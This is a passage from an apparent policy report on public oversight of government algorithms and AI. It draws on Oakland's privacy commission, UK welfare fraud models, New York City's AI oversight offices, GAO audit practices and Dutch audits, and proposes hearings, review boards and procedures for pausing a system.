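| Crime laboratory's DNA equipment | The laboratory's work, its data, and the commission's own role | Favourable, without figures on race |
| Drones | None | Favourable |
| Infrared cameras on helicopters | None | Favourable |
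| Livestream transmitters | None | Favourable |
| Violence prevention department's case database | None | Favourable, with changes to the policy |

Every vote was 5–0. The commission had good reason not to discuss the transmitters, since police had not used them in 2025, but it still found that their benefits to the community outweighed their costs. The lack of questions about drones is harder to explain. But the minutes are short, and members may have said more than the clerk wrote down.

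The licence-plate item was more productive. Police wanted to share plate data with the public works department and the city attorney to help catch people who dump rubbish. The commission recommended approval, but asked police to address how effective the sharing was in their next annual report. A panel that meets only once can't do this, because it won't be there to review the next report. The request didn't name a measure, so police could answer it with a single success story. It would have been stronger if it had asked for figures such as the number of fines that resulted and the number that the city later withdrew.

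Commissioners intervened more at other meetings. In March they asked police to use a standard template for reports on their work with federal task forces. In April police agreed to add a missing statement about violations to a report on pen registers, which track whom a phone contacts. At the same meeting, the commission struck out a request to change the supplier of a records search tool and voted 5–1 that any new supplier must follow the existing policy.

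### What the commissioners had in front of them

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's papers for the June meeting include the full licence-plate report. Oakland's 290 cameras read plates 638,747,333 times in 2025. Police logged 425 successes, including 162 arrests and the recovery of 51 guns. The body of the report gives no count of drivers officers stopped because of a misread plate or an outdated list.

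Some of the figures are inconsistent. Police reported 1,099,837 alerts for the year, but the next paragraph lists 620,331 for stolen plates and 528,600 from other agencies' lists, which add up to more than that total. Some alerts may count under both types. But the report also gives 330,905 as the 2025 figure for other agencies' lists in one place and as the 2024 figure in another, which looks like a mistake. It also gives two totals for recovered vehicles, 174 and 25. Police had switched off notifications for stolen plates and stolen vehicles because officers could not keep up with them, so more than half of the year's alerts probably reached nobody. The draft minutes record no questions about the inconsistent figures or the disabled notifications.

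Staff audited 496 randomly chosen searches and found a report or incident number in 488 of them and a type of crime in all of them. This tested only whether officers had filled in the form. To find misuse, an auditor would have to open the case and check whether the plate was related to it. Police said they knew of no violations. Anyone checking that statement needed the search logs, and police had yet to complete five of the year's 16 public records requests, four of which asked for such logs.

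Police also asked to leave out the breakdown by race because the cameras cannot determine anyone's race. But officers made 162 arrests with the cameras' help and could presumably report the race of the people they arrested.

A commissioner who reads a table closely can sometimes find a much less flattering figure than the one in the summary. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones, and software and human listeners check its recordings for gunfire. In the report for April's meeting, police said that 45 of the city's 595 shootings, or 8%, had produced no alert for no known reason. The table above that sentence shows 244 shootings without an alert, or 41%. Police reached the lower figure by excluding shootings that were outside the microphones' coverage area, took place on holidays, left no casings that officers could find, or happened where the surroundings might have interfered with detection.

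Some of these exclusions are fair, since a microphone cannot pick up a shot on the other side of the city. But about 534 of the shootings happened inside the covered area, and the system missed 181 of them, roughly a third. The official description of the system, reprinted in the same report, says it will provide alerts for "virtually all gunshots" in that area. All six commissioners who voted gave the report a favourable recommendation. The police deserve credit for counting the misses, which their report for 2024 did not do.

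That earlier report was also late. Police dated it August 2025, but it was on the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's agenda for February 2026, 13 months after the end of the year it described and two months before the next report. Two of the commission's nine seats were vacant by then. The June agenda listed only five commissioners, the minimum for a quorum, so one absence would have prevented the meeting.

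### The item of 2 July

Thirteen days after the June meeting, San Francisco's police chief disclosed the improper searches made through the regional intelligence centre. Oakland's commission included a report on its 2 July agenda about allegations that the same centre and another intelligence network had broken state law by accessing Flock data.

The commission could take up the allegations within 15 days because it already had a date, a room and members who had read the department's figures four weeks before. This speed is an advantage of a standing body. However, the agenda does not establish that anyone searched Oakland's data unlawfully, and it lists the item for information only, not for a decision.

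The yearly report had not prepared the commission well for the question. Police had listed the intelligence centre among the agencies with access in 2024 but not in 2025, and the draft minutes do not record anyone asking when its access had ended. The audit covered searches by Oakland's own staff. Police relied on a compliance statement from Flock for information on data breaches. If a commissioner had asked in June which ten agencies searched Oakland's data most often, and on whose behalf, the commission might have learned of the problem before San Francisco announced it.

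A fair criticism of the commission is that it only advises. The council may reject its recommendation, and the commission itself imposes no penalty on a department that reports late or answers vaguely. Its advice still has some effect when the council acts on it. In April 2026, Oakland's police wrote a stricter agreement for agencies that want access to plate data, following restrictions the council had adopted. The council's authority changed the rules, so regular hearings need a reliable way to get recommendations to someone who can give orders.

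### The UK's welfare department before Parliament

The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examines how departments spend public money. It has questioned senior officials of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in each of the past four years, so the sessions work much like a standing hearing, although they cover far more than software. Public Accounts Committee (2023) is the transcript of one such session, on the department's annual accounts. After the December 2024 session, officials sent letters, the committee published a report eight weeks later, and the government responded in May 2025 (Public Accounts Committee, *DWP Customer Service and Accounts 2023-24*, 2024).

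The committee had to ask more than once for evidence about the fairness of DWP's fraud model for Universal Credit advances. It had recommended a yearly report to Parliament on how data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and groups protected by equality law. The legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had mentioned a fairness analysis but withheld the results, saying only that they raised no immediate concerns. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an analysis from February 2024, possibly the same one, which the charity obtained through a freedom of information request. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Such disparities do not prove discrimination, but Parliament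 could hardly assess them without access to the results.

Neil Couling, a director general, then publicly promised the committee that analysts who did not run the models would oversee the work, and that the next annual accounts would include publishable results, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the committee still concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department published its fairness assessment in July 2025. The hearings were not the only pressure on it to do so, since the charity's requests and the press had also pushed for publication.

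The assessment covered only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects. The Department for Work and Pensions said it would analyse a characteristic only if at least 70% of people had answered the question about it, and too few of the people the model referred had done so. The assessment did find that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials were no more likely to refuse them an advance. The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, discussed the findings with the department and took no further action (IMA, 2026).

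Repeated questions also produced a figure for the model's benefits. According to the assessment, the model had helped to more than halve estimated advances fraud. Peter Schofield, the department's top official, later wrote to the committee that it had directly saved under £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* calls this the first public disclosure of such figures. The total excludes any fraud the model may have deterred. But losses that might have reached £100 million a year had fallen to between nothing and £60 million, so most of the drop must have had other causes.

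Officials can also easily avoid a question that does not match their categories. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the requested rates. The reply may be literally correct, because a referral from the advances model does not open a fraud investigation. A rule requiring the same table at every hearing would leave less room for such distinctions.

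Four weeks later the Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject, and DWP described a live test of a model that chooses which Universal Credit claims staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department said staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers warned the model could disadvantage some claimants. The warnings have some basis. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes much of this technology, cites internal analyses in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that found disparities in several of the department's pilot tools.

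The committee can follow up at next year's session, when the test should have produced results. MPs could ask what share of the claims selected by the model contained an error, what the share was among claims selected at random for staff to review, and how both shares differed by group. They should ask for the answers in writing, because spoken evidence can be wrong. DWP's *Public Accounts Committee Oral Evidence Session* (2025) shows that, after the December 2025 session, the department had to correct what it had told MPs about spending on case reviews. Letters can be slow to reach the public, though. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on the effectiveness of the advances model, is dated 10 July, but the committee did not publish it until 3 September.

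### Other standing hearings, and the lack of studies

Some police forces report regularly to a civilian board, such as San Francisco's Police Commission or San Diego's privacy board. Since 2019, Detroit's police have had to send the city's Board of Police Commissioners a weekly report on facial recognition. In February 2023, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, after a false facial recognition match. Weekly counts of searches and leads could not have prevented this on their own, because nobody can tell a false lead from a correct one without investigating it.

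No study seems to have measured whether standing hearings reduce wrongful decisions or shorten the time that faults last. The evidence consists of cases like these, in which the effect of the hearing usually can't be separated from the effects of the press coverage, lawsuits and records requests around it. A government could find out by introducing hearings in stages. For example, it could start them at a randomly chosen half of its regional benefits offices a year before the rest, and compare how long each group took to correct a fault after the first warning.

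### Rules for a usable hearing

The hypothetical agency handles enough claims to need a hearing every quarter. A system that affects a few hundred people could have one a year. The agency publishes its data six weeks after the quarter ends and holds the hearing two weeks later, which gives claimants' groups and journalists time to read the figures. If the data are late, the hearing should go ahead on the same date, with the delay as the first item on the agenda. Otherwise an agency could avoid a bad hearing by publishing its data late.

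The official responsible for each system must attend in person, along with the head of the team that rechecks denials. A press officer, or a deputy who can't answer questions without consulting the department, is not an acceptable substitute. The supplier should send an engineer who knows the software, and the agency can require this in the contract.

The panel can ask whatever it likes, but it should put these questions every time:

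1. What has changed since the last hearing in the software, the data, the law or the staff?
2. How many decisions were wrong, which groups did they affect, and how large is the margin of error?
3. Which alarms sounded, when did the responsible official hear of each one, and what did that official do?
4. Which systems, or outside sources of flags, has the agency started using, stopped using or renamed?
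5. Which promises from earlier hearings has it not yet kept?

Claimants can describe harm that the agency does not count. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes the effect of repeated reviews of her Universal Credit claim by DWP, which knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Nothing links her case to the model that DWP is testing, and one account cannot show how common the experience is. But it suggests that the number of people DWP has reviewed more than once in a year is worth requesting, since a table of total reviews would not include it.

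If only volunteers speak, the panel will hear mostly from people who are confident or already have a lawyer. The agency could also write to a random sample of the claimants its reviewers found were wrongly denied, and offer to pay for their time and travel. Claimants should be able to speak by telephone or anonymously, since few people want to discuss their rent arrears on a public recording. Caseworkers also need protection so that they can contradict their managers.

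Officials will not have every answer at the hearing. The clerk should list each unanswered question, and the agency should post written replies within two weeks on the page where it publishes its data. The next hearing should open with that list.

An advisory panel can't force anyone to attend a hearing. The simplest solution is for a legislative committee, which can summon witnesses and documents, to hold the hearing itself or issue a summons when the panel asks for one. A stricter rule could end an agency's permission to use a system if its report is late. At a benefits agency, however, claimants would wait longer for their money while staff decided every claim by hand. The rule could instead stop the software from denying claims but let it continue approving them.

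### An agenda for the invented agency

Suppose that the invented agency's reviewers recheck 600 denials from January to March. At the normal rate of 5%, they would expect 30 to be wrong, but they find 72. That is almost eight standard deviations above the expected number, so chance cannot explain it. The estimated wrongful denial rate is 12%, plus or minus 2.6 points. Of the quarter's 60,000 denials, between about 5,600 and 8,800 were wrong, compared with 3,000 in a normal quarter.

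The head of the review team brings a breakdown.

| Claimant's wages | Wrong denials in a normal quarter | Wrong denials this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 19 of 60 (32%) | 64 of 200 (32%) |
| Steady | 11 of 540 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| All | 30 of 600 (5%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |

The hearing takes place on 26 May and lasts two and a half hours.

| Minutes | Item | Who answers | What the panel needs to learn |
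|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Promises made in February | Director of claims | Which ones the agency has kept |
| 10–30 | The 72 wrong denials | Head of the review team | Whom they affected, and since when |
| 30–60 | The agency's response | Director of claims | Who knew, and why the denials continued |
| 60–90 | Testimony | Three wrongly denied claimants and a caseworker | What the case files leave out |
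| 90–105 | How the software estimates wages | Supplier's engineer | Whether it could use weekly payslips, and how soon |
| 105–120 | Fraud flag and medical summaries | Head of investigations and director of claims | What has changed since February |
| 120–140 | Public comment | Anyone who wishes to speak | Problems that nobody has listed |
| 140–150 | Written questions | Panel | Who will answer each one by 9 June |

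The director of claims may say that the software has not become less accurate, and the table supports this. As in the earlier example, the rise came from a local employer's move to casual contracts. The panel should then ask why the agency accepted a 32% error rate for anybody. It might also ask itself why it missed that rate at every earlier hearing, when the overall figure of 5% looked normal.

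The monthly counts were 22, 27 and 23, all above the agency's alarm level of 20. January's result arrived in mid-February, so the director had known of a likely fault for six weeks when the quarter ended. At 1,400 extra wrongful denials a month, about 2,100 people lost a payment in that time. If the agency has still done nothing by the day of the hearing, another 2,600 will have lost one. The half hour on the agency's response is the most important item because the monthly test had already found the fault, and the panel's job is to establish why nobody acted on it.

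A claimant who works casual warehouse shifts could then explain that she received most of her quarter's pay in December, before she claimed, and that the software spread it over weeks in which she earned nothing. The panel would understand the fault better from her account than from the table. The caseworker might add that the payslips were in the file all along, but staff have four minutes for each claim.

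### Panels of citizens

Members of such a panel need not be politicians or experts. Supporters of standing citizen panels want to choose members by lot, as courts do with juries, and give them a fixed term. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council of this kind since 2019. Its 24 members choose subjects for larger citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations.

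Panel members chosen by lot would not owe their seats to the officials they question, and they would include people who would never apply to join a commission. Replacing a third of the members every six months would keep some experience on the panel. But a lottery among all adults can leave out the people who matter most, those who claim the benefit. If one adult in twenty claims it, a panel of 24 would have no claimants 29% of the time, so some members should be drawn only from claimants.

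New members would also depend heavily on whoever briefs them. If the agency's own staff explained the figures, the panel might never hear that the error rate is much higher for casual workers than overall. The panel needs an adviser whom the agency does not choose or pay. Even then, a citizen panel would probably be better at judging whether an explanation is acceptable than at finding an error in a table, so a legislature could ask it to sit alongside a specialist committee.

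### Cost, turnout and theatre

Hearings take staff time, but less than one full-time post. If twelve of the invented agency's officials each spent three days on each of four hearings a year, they would spend 144 working days in total. Most of the data would exist anyway. The time is harder to justify when a city gives every tool the same attention. Oakland's commission could have approved the unused transmitters and other routine items in a single vote and spent the time on license plate readers.

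Public hearings may attract few people. The draft minutes of Oakland's meetings in March, April and June have nothing under the heading for public comment. This may reflect poor note-taking, but a Thursday meeting at five o'clock is inconvenient for anyone with a late shift or small children. Hearings can still be useful with a low turnout if the panel has a duty to ask the main questions itself, but an agency can't treat low attendance as a sign that claimants are content.

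The most serious worry is that hearings become a formality that officials use to make a poor system look well supervised. A department that receives a favourable recommendation every year can cite it to the council, the press and the courts, even if nobody discussed the report. Unanimous votes do not prove that a hearing was a formality, because some reports deserve approval.

A better test is whether anything changes after the hearings. The clerk could keep a public list of all the panel's requests, showing when the agency met each one and what it did. If two years of hearings lead to no new figures, corrected rules or changed decisions, the legislature should give the panel stronger powers or close it.

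## Review boards, auditors and inspectors

A hearing panel can ask the director of claims why nobody acted on an alarm, but it has to judge the answer mostly from the information officials provide. A review board is a permanent body, inside or outside the agency, that examines systems and recommends or orders changes. Auditors, inspectors and regulators do related work with different powers. The table lists their usual powers, which vary by country and city.

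| Body | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board inside the agency | Any record, if its chair is senior enough | Tests and changes before approval | Any of the agency's systems, if the head of the agency agrees |
| Central oversight office | What agencies report, and sometimes the software | Reports, assessments and common standards | Depends on the law that created it |
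| Legislative auditor or inspector general | Nearly all of the agency's records | Documents, interviews and a formal reply | Nothing |
| Regulator or ombudsman | Records that bear on a complaint or on the law it enforces | Documents and explanations | A regulator can often order a stop, but an ombudsman can usually only recommend one |

The internal board can act fastest but is the least independent. Auditors are much more independent but have to persuade someone else to act. Regulators may be both independent and able to act themselves, though they often get involved after the harm has happened.

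### Boards inside the agency

Memorandum M-25-21 requires the largest US federal agencies to convene an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an official of similar rank. The board includes officials responsible for areas such as technology, data and budgets. For high-impact AI, someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment.

Insiders have advantages as reviewers. A deputy secretary outranks the head of any programme and can settle a dispute in one meeting. An inside reviewer may also know the data's weaknesses, as HMRC's experienced staff did with travel records.

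The weakness is that the memorandum makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI as well as governing it. A White House fact sheet described the officers as advocates for AI, yet the same officers certify pilots and grant waivers. An officer whose superiors track the number of new tools has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence generously, even without intending to mislead. If a small test put the invented agency's wrongful denial rate at 8%, plus or minus 4 points, the officer could truthfully report that the result was consistent with the normal 5%.

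The chief AI officer is under constant pressure to launch systems, while a scandal may come years later, when the officer has moved to another job. Wanting to avoid a scandal may therefore not be enough to make the officer cautious. The in-house reviewer does not solve this problem, because a reviewer who had no part in developing the system may still work for the chief AI officer. It would be safer for reviewers to report to the deputy secretary, and for the chief AI officer to have no say in their pay or promotion.

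### New York City's attempts at a central office

A central office can compare agencies and employ specialists whom a small agency could not afford. New York City has been working towards one since 2018, when it set up a task force on automated decision systems. Under the city council's law, the mayor or a deputy appointed the members and the chair. The task force took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to publish a report, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*. Two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the council in April 2019 that the city had not given them information about any system it used. Without that information, the task force could do little more than recommend general principles.

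New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms officer. The next mayor, Eric Adams, eliminated it in 2022 and moved its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation. In October 2023, that office published an AI plan with 37 actions.

A year later, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked Alex Foard, an official at the technology office, whether it monitored the tools that agencies reported using. Foard said monitoring was a commitment for the plan's second year. When Gutiérrez asked what monitoring meant, Foard replied, "that's something that we need to be working on getting more specific about", according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's current and future role in monitoring AI tools used by agencies*. The office intended to identify risks, put safeguards in place and check that they worked, but Foard said it had few examples to follow and was building the process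 from scratch. Some examples existed by then, including Canada's directive and the monitoring practices that GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, had published in 2021.

The city later said it had "addressed" 35 of the 37 actions but did not make clear which ones it had finished. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) is dated 16 October, but in late November the city was still promising to publish its next progress report within weeks.

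Gutiérrez complained mainly that agencies could ignore the plan. When the New York City Council announced the GUARD Act, a package of three bills, it said the plan's guidance was voluntary and lacked enforcement. The council passed the package on 25 November 2025, voting 48 to 0 for the bill creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists all three bills as enacted. Local Law 188 creates the office, Local Law 193 provides for minimum standards for agencies' use of AI, and Local Law 195 requires a public list of the AI systems that the office has assessed before launch.

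The council strengthened the bill during its passage. The first version, New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, let the office analyse the tools that agencies provided to it, give advice, investigate complaints and publish reports. The final version added "corrective action", according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199*. That term could cover anything from retraining staff to switching off a tool, and the office's first serious dispute with an agency will probably settle its meaning. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the council that the legislation also lacked specific audit criteria.

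The office was due to exist by June 2026. City Hall said in August that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing more by September, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The office had therefore announced no assessments or complaint figures.

A state audit published on 27 August found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023. The technology office had still not finished its work on monitoring accuracy and bias, Smart Cities Dive reports. Risk assessments were voluntary or consultative, and there was no formal process for public concerns. The audit described conditions in April, before the new office was due, so it is evidence of the work the office faces, not of its performance.

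Six people may not be enough. If a thorough assessment took one person three months, they would need 43 months to assess the 86 tools that agencies reported for 2025, even if they handled no complaints or new tools. The office will have to start with the tools that could do the most harm. It should also extend its public list to tools already in use, because a list of assessments made before launch could leave out all 86.

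A central office that relies on agencies to report their own AI tools may miss some. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that only 13 of the state government's roughly 100 agencies had publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public. The others may have had none, but a central office can't be sure without checking their contracts.

### GAO's monitoring practices

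GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so its auditors do not have to wait for an agency to volunteer information. Inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress, and they can subpoena documents from suppliers. But their independence has limits. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the one at Veterans Affairs.

GAO's 2021 framework for auditing AI has four parts, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. The monitoring part contains five practices, which an auditor could apply to the invented benefits agency like this:

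| Practice | Question for the invented agency |
|---|---|
| Plan continuous or routine monitoring | Who rechecks the 200 denials each month, and when must they finish? |
| Set an acceptable range for drift | How far can the share of claimants with irregular wages rise before staff investigate? |
| Document results and corrections | What did the director of claims do after the alarm in mid-February? |
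| Keep assessing whether the system is useful | Would caseworkers now make fewer mistakes without it? |
| Set conditions for expanding its use | How accurate must the fraud flag be before it can stop a payment? |

The last question would have been useful at HMRC, which expanded its travel-data checks after removing a safeguard it had used in the pilot. But GAO, like OMB, lets each agency set the numbers, so the auditor has to judge whether the agency's range for drift makes sense.

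GAO applied eleven practices from the framework to a Homeland Security tool that detects personal information in reports of cyber threats. In 2024 it reported that the department had fully implemented four of them, partly implemented five and not implemented two. The department had not documented where the tool's development data came from or assessed whether that data was reliable. Asking only whether the tool worked might not have uncovered either gap.

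### Two audits of AI chat tools

In October 2023 New York City launched an AI chatbot on MyCity, its portal for city services, to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024 journalists at The Markup found that the chatbot had wrongly told employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers.

The New York City comptroller, who audits city agencies, later examined the whole MyCity programme. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity system* found that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information, that the childcare portal's functions were limited and ineffective, and that MyCity still could not track how well agencies performed. The comptroller blamed poor project management and contract oversight. The city had spent over $100 million on MyCity, and the technology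 office wanted another $81 million for 2026.

The technology office rejected every recommendation and chose to change nothing, according to a summary by the New York City Comptroller (2025). Politics may have made the rejection easier, because the comptroller, Brad Lander, had run for mayor that year while Adams was mayor. Either way, the comptroller had no power to overrule the office. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down and gave saving money as one reason.

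The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, which rejected the audit, was also responsible for the city's AI oversight. For 2025 it reported using eight algorithmic tools of its own. The first version of the GUARD Act would have had the city's technology commissioner set up the new oversight office and the mayor appoint its director. How the new office handles the technology office's own tools is therefore a useful test of its independence.

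The Veterans Affairs inspector general warned in January 2026 that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of AI chat tools. The service had approved two such tools for clinical staff to use with patients' information. Two officials responsible for AI had managed the work together informally, and had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre when they approved the tools.

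The inspector general questioned whether the department would notice if one of the tools injured a patient, but did not report any such injury. For instance, if a summary left out an allergy, a doctor might correct it without telling anyone, and the same omission could recur in another hospital. The inspector general published the warning before completing the review, which gave the department a chance to act sooner. Auditors of other systems could do the same when they find a serious gap early.

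### Dutch audits, regulators and ombudsmen

The Netherlands Court of Audit is independent of ministers, but it can only recommend changes. In 2022 it published an audit of nine government algorithms, covering governance, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The problems with the other six included weak control over how an algorithm performed, possible bias, and the risk of unauthorised access. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in the software they used to predict where crime was likely. The court had not chosen the nine at random, so the results can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms.

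The court published a wider follow-up in October 2024. Seventy government organisations told it about 433 AI systems, only about 5% of which were in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and for 35% they did not know whether the system was performing as expected.

This survey covered many systems rather than retesting the same nine, so it can't show whether the six had improved. But it suggests that a well-publicised audit had not led most organisations to run similar checks themselves. The organisations reported their own systems, and are more likely to have overlooked some than to have invented them.

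A regulator can impose penalties. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data in childcare benefits, but the scandal had already brought down the government. Fining a public body mostly moves public money between accounts, so an order to stop using the data would probably do more for claimants. Data protection law also covers only some faults. It would not have been an obvious way to challenge Australia's automatic cancellations, which were unlawful because the law no longer required officials to cancel.

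An ombudsman can investigate that kind of fault. Australia's did so thoroughly, but published its findings 13 months after the department had paused the main cancellations. Ombudsmen are best at establishing what happened and who is owed a remedy, but an agency can't rely on them to alert it to faults.

### Why periodic approval fits AI agents poorly

Review boards, auditors and inspectors can judge a system more easily if it stays the same between reviews. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps using other programs. For example, the hypothetical agency might let an agent read a claim, look up wages, request a missing document and update the file.

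*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as a new type of data, a new feature or a move from prototype to wider use. The agencies did not generally treat oversight as continuous after approval. Only one official mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority.

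This arrangement works if important changes are few and someone notices them. An agent can create far more of them, for instance by combining databases in ways nobody had planned. Suppose the invented agency's agent takes five actions on each of 100,000 monthly claims, or 500,000 actions a month. If an official spent one minute approving each, the agency would need about 52 full-time staff just for approvals. If the agency sought approval only when it launched the agent, nobody would examine any of the actions that followed.

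Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents, because staff there can recognise a bad result. But they think some central oversight should remain, because the agent may also influence how those staff judge cases. They recommend separate monitoring tools for technical teams and caseworkers, since a caseworker needs to see what happened to a claim without having to read a software log. They also warn designers not to assume that every step will be visible, because many agencies still use old computer systems and partly manual processes.

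A review board could approve limits on what an AI agent may do instead of approving each action. It would decide which databases the agent can open, which changes it can make and how many claims it can handle in a day. Software would enforce those limits, caseworkers would recheck a random sample of claims, and the board would examine the sample and any attempts to exceed the limits.

The evidence is thin. The researchers recruited all six officials through an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so the officials were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. The interviews covered existing oversight, and the conclusions about agents are largely inferred from that. Still, the inference does not depend much on the sample, because any agency that looks only at planned changes will miss what software does between those changes.

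### The case against adding another body

Adding reviewers can delay repairs as well as launches. Suppose a board meets every three months and must approve every change to the invented agency's software. A repair would wait six weeks on average, and a fault that causes 1,400 extra wrongful denials a month would cause 2,100 during that wait. The agency should therefore be able to make urgent repairs before the board reviews them.

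Slow approval can also change what staff propose. Some of the German officials said they narrowed their projects before involving the compliance units. This may remove a dangerous feature, but it may also remove a useful one without anyone outside the team knowing. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer of New York City, asked whether the new office's reviews would be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough to allow testing of low-risk tools.

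Adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of faults found, because each reviewer may rely on the other to catch them. Suppose one reviewer, knowing that nobody else will check, finds 80% of serious faults. The agency adds a second, and both become less careful, so each finds only half. If they miss faults independently of each other, together they will find 75%. HMRC had a version of this problem, because the cross-government board reviewed its data sharing but not its use of the matches.

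New York officials also objected to overlap. Foard told the council that the proposed office might unintentionally dismantle work already under way and take over some duties of the city's human rights commission, according to citymeetings.nyc (2024). The concern about the commission was reasonable, since a person with a discrimination complaint should not have to guess which office to contact. The concern about dismantling existing work was weaker for monitoring, because Foard said the city was still building its monitoring process.

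A government should first consider giving an existing auditor better access and more staff. A new body makes sense when nobody has the job of checking systems between audits. In either case, the law should leave the director of claims responsible for the system's results, so that the director cannot use a board's approval as an excuse for ignoring an alarm.

### How to recognise a board with real power

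An outsider can test a board by asking for evidence of five things.

The board must have access to raw records because it can't check the accuracy of slides and summaries without them. Its staff should be able to draw a random sample from the decision log without asking the director of claims to select the files. New York's 2018 task force had experts but no such access.

The board also needs its own budget, set by the legislature for several years at a time. If it rereads 50 of the invented agency's 200 sampled denials each month and each takes three hours, the 150 hours of work will require roughly one full-time reviewer. The board will need more staff to examine the software and investigate complaints. The agency should not be able to cut those posts after a critical report, and a new mayor should not be able to abolish the board as easily as Adams abolished the algorithms officer's post.

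The board should publish its findings on a fixed date without needing the agency's permission. The agency can correct factual errors and add a response, but it should not be able to edit the conclusions. Personal details and active fraud investigations may justify withholding part of a report. The board should then publish how many passages it withheld and the reason for each.

The agency should have a deadline, such as 30 days, to accept or reject each recommendation in writing. A deadline alone would not have helped with MyCity, because the technology office replied and rejected every recommendation. A rejected recommendation should go automatically to the next regular public hearing, where the responsible official must defend the decision.

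Finally, the board should be able to suspend a system, or at least the part that is doing harm. A mistaken suspension would hurt people too, so the power could be limited to automatic denials, and each suspension could expire after 30 days unless the board renews it. A minister could overrule the board, but only in writing and in public. In the invented agency, the alarm sounded in mid-February and the hearing was on 26 May. If the board had confirmed the fault with a second sample and suspended automatic denials on 1 March, it could have prevented about 4,000 wrongful denials before the hearing.

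## Pausing a system, correcting its decisions and compensating people

Suppose the invented agency suspends automatic denials on 1 March. Since the fault began in January, the software has issued 40,000 denials with an error rate of 12%, so about 4,800 of them are wrong. The suspension protects people who claim from March onwards, but it does not help those already wrongly denied, and the agency does not yet know who they are.

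### From the alarm to the restart

The agency could follow this procedure, counting most deadlines from the alarm in mid-February.

| Step | Deadline | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault | 2 weeks | Rechecks a second random sample of 200 denials |
| Decide whether to pause | The day the result arrives | The director of claims pauses automatic denials, or publishes the reasons for not doing so |
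| Switch to the fallback | The next working day | Lets the software go on approving claims, while caseworkers decide those it would have denied |
| Find the cause | 4 weeks | Compares the wrong denials with the correct ones |
| Trace the people affected | 5 weeks | Lists every denial that the fault could have changed |
| Decide those claims again | 4 months | Uses staff who did not make the first decision |
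| Notify and repay | A week after each new decision | Sends the money without asking for a new application |
| Retest and restart | None | Restarts only when the repaired software meets a written standard |

The agency treats 16 or more errors in the second sample as confirmation. It would find that many only about 4% of the time if the error rate were normal, but 97% of the time if the rate were 12%. If the director has not decided by the deadline, the pause should begin automatically, so that nobody can keep the software running by delaying the decision.

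The agency needs to know the cause before it can tell whose claims to reopen. Its software was wrongly denying claims from 640 people with irregular wages every month even before the rise in January. That is 7,680 wrong denials a year, more than in the two months that set off the alarm. If the agency reopened only claims from January and February, it would leave all of those earlier denials uncorrected.

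The letter to each person should explain the mistake in plain language. AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* proposes telling people which part of a decision used AI and what personal data went into it, and letting them correct that data in an appeal to a human reviewer. This would help people who are refused a second time.

To retest the repaired software, the agency can run it on the files its staff have decided again, including the correct denials, and withhold half of those files from the supplier. The software could then run for a month without affecting anyone, while caseworkers decide the same claims. The standard for restarting should limit errors in claims involving irregular wages, as well as errors across all claims.

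### Why the agency must settle this before launch

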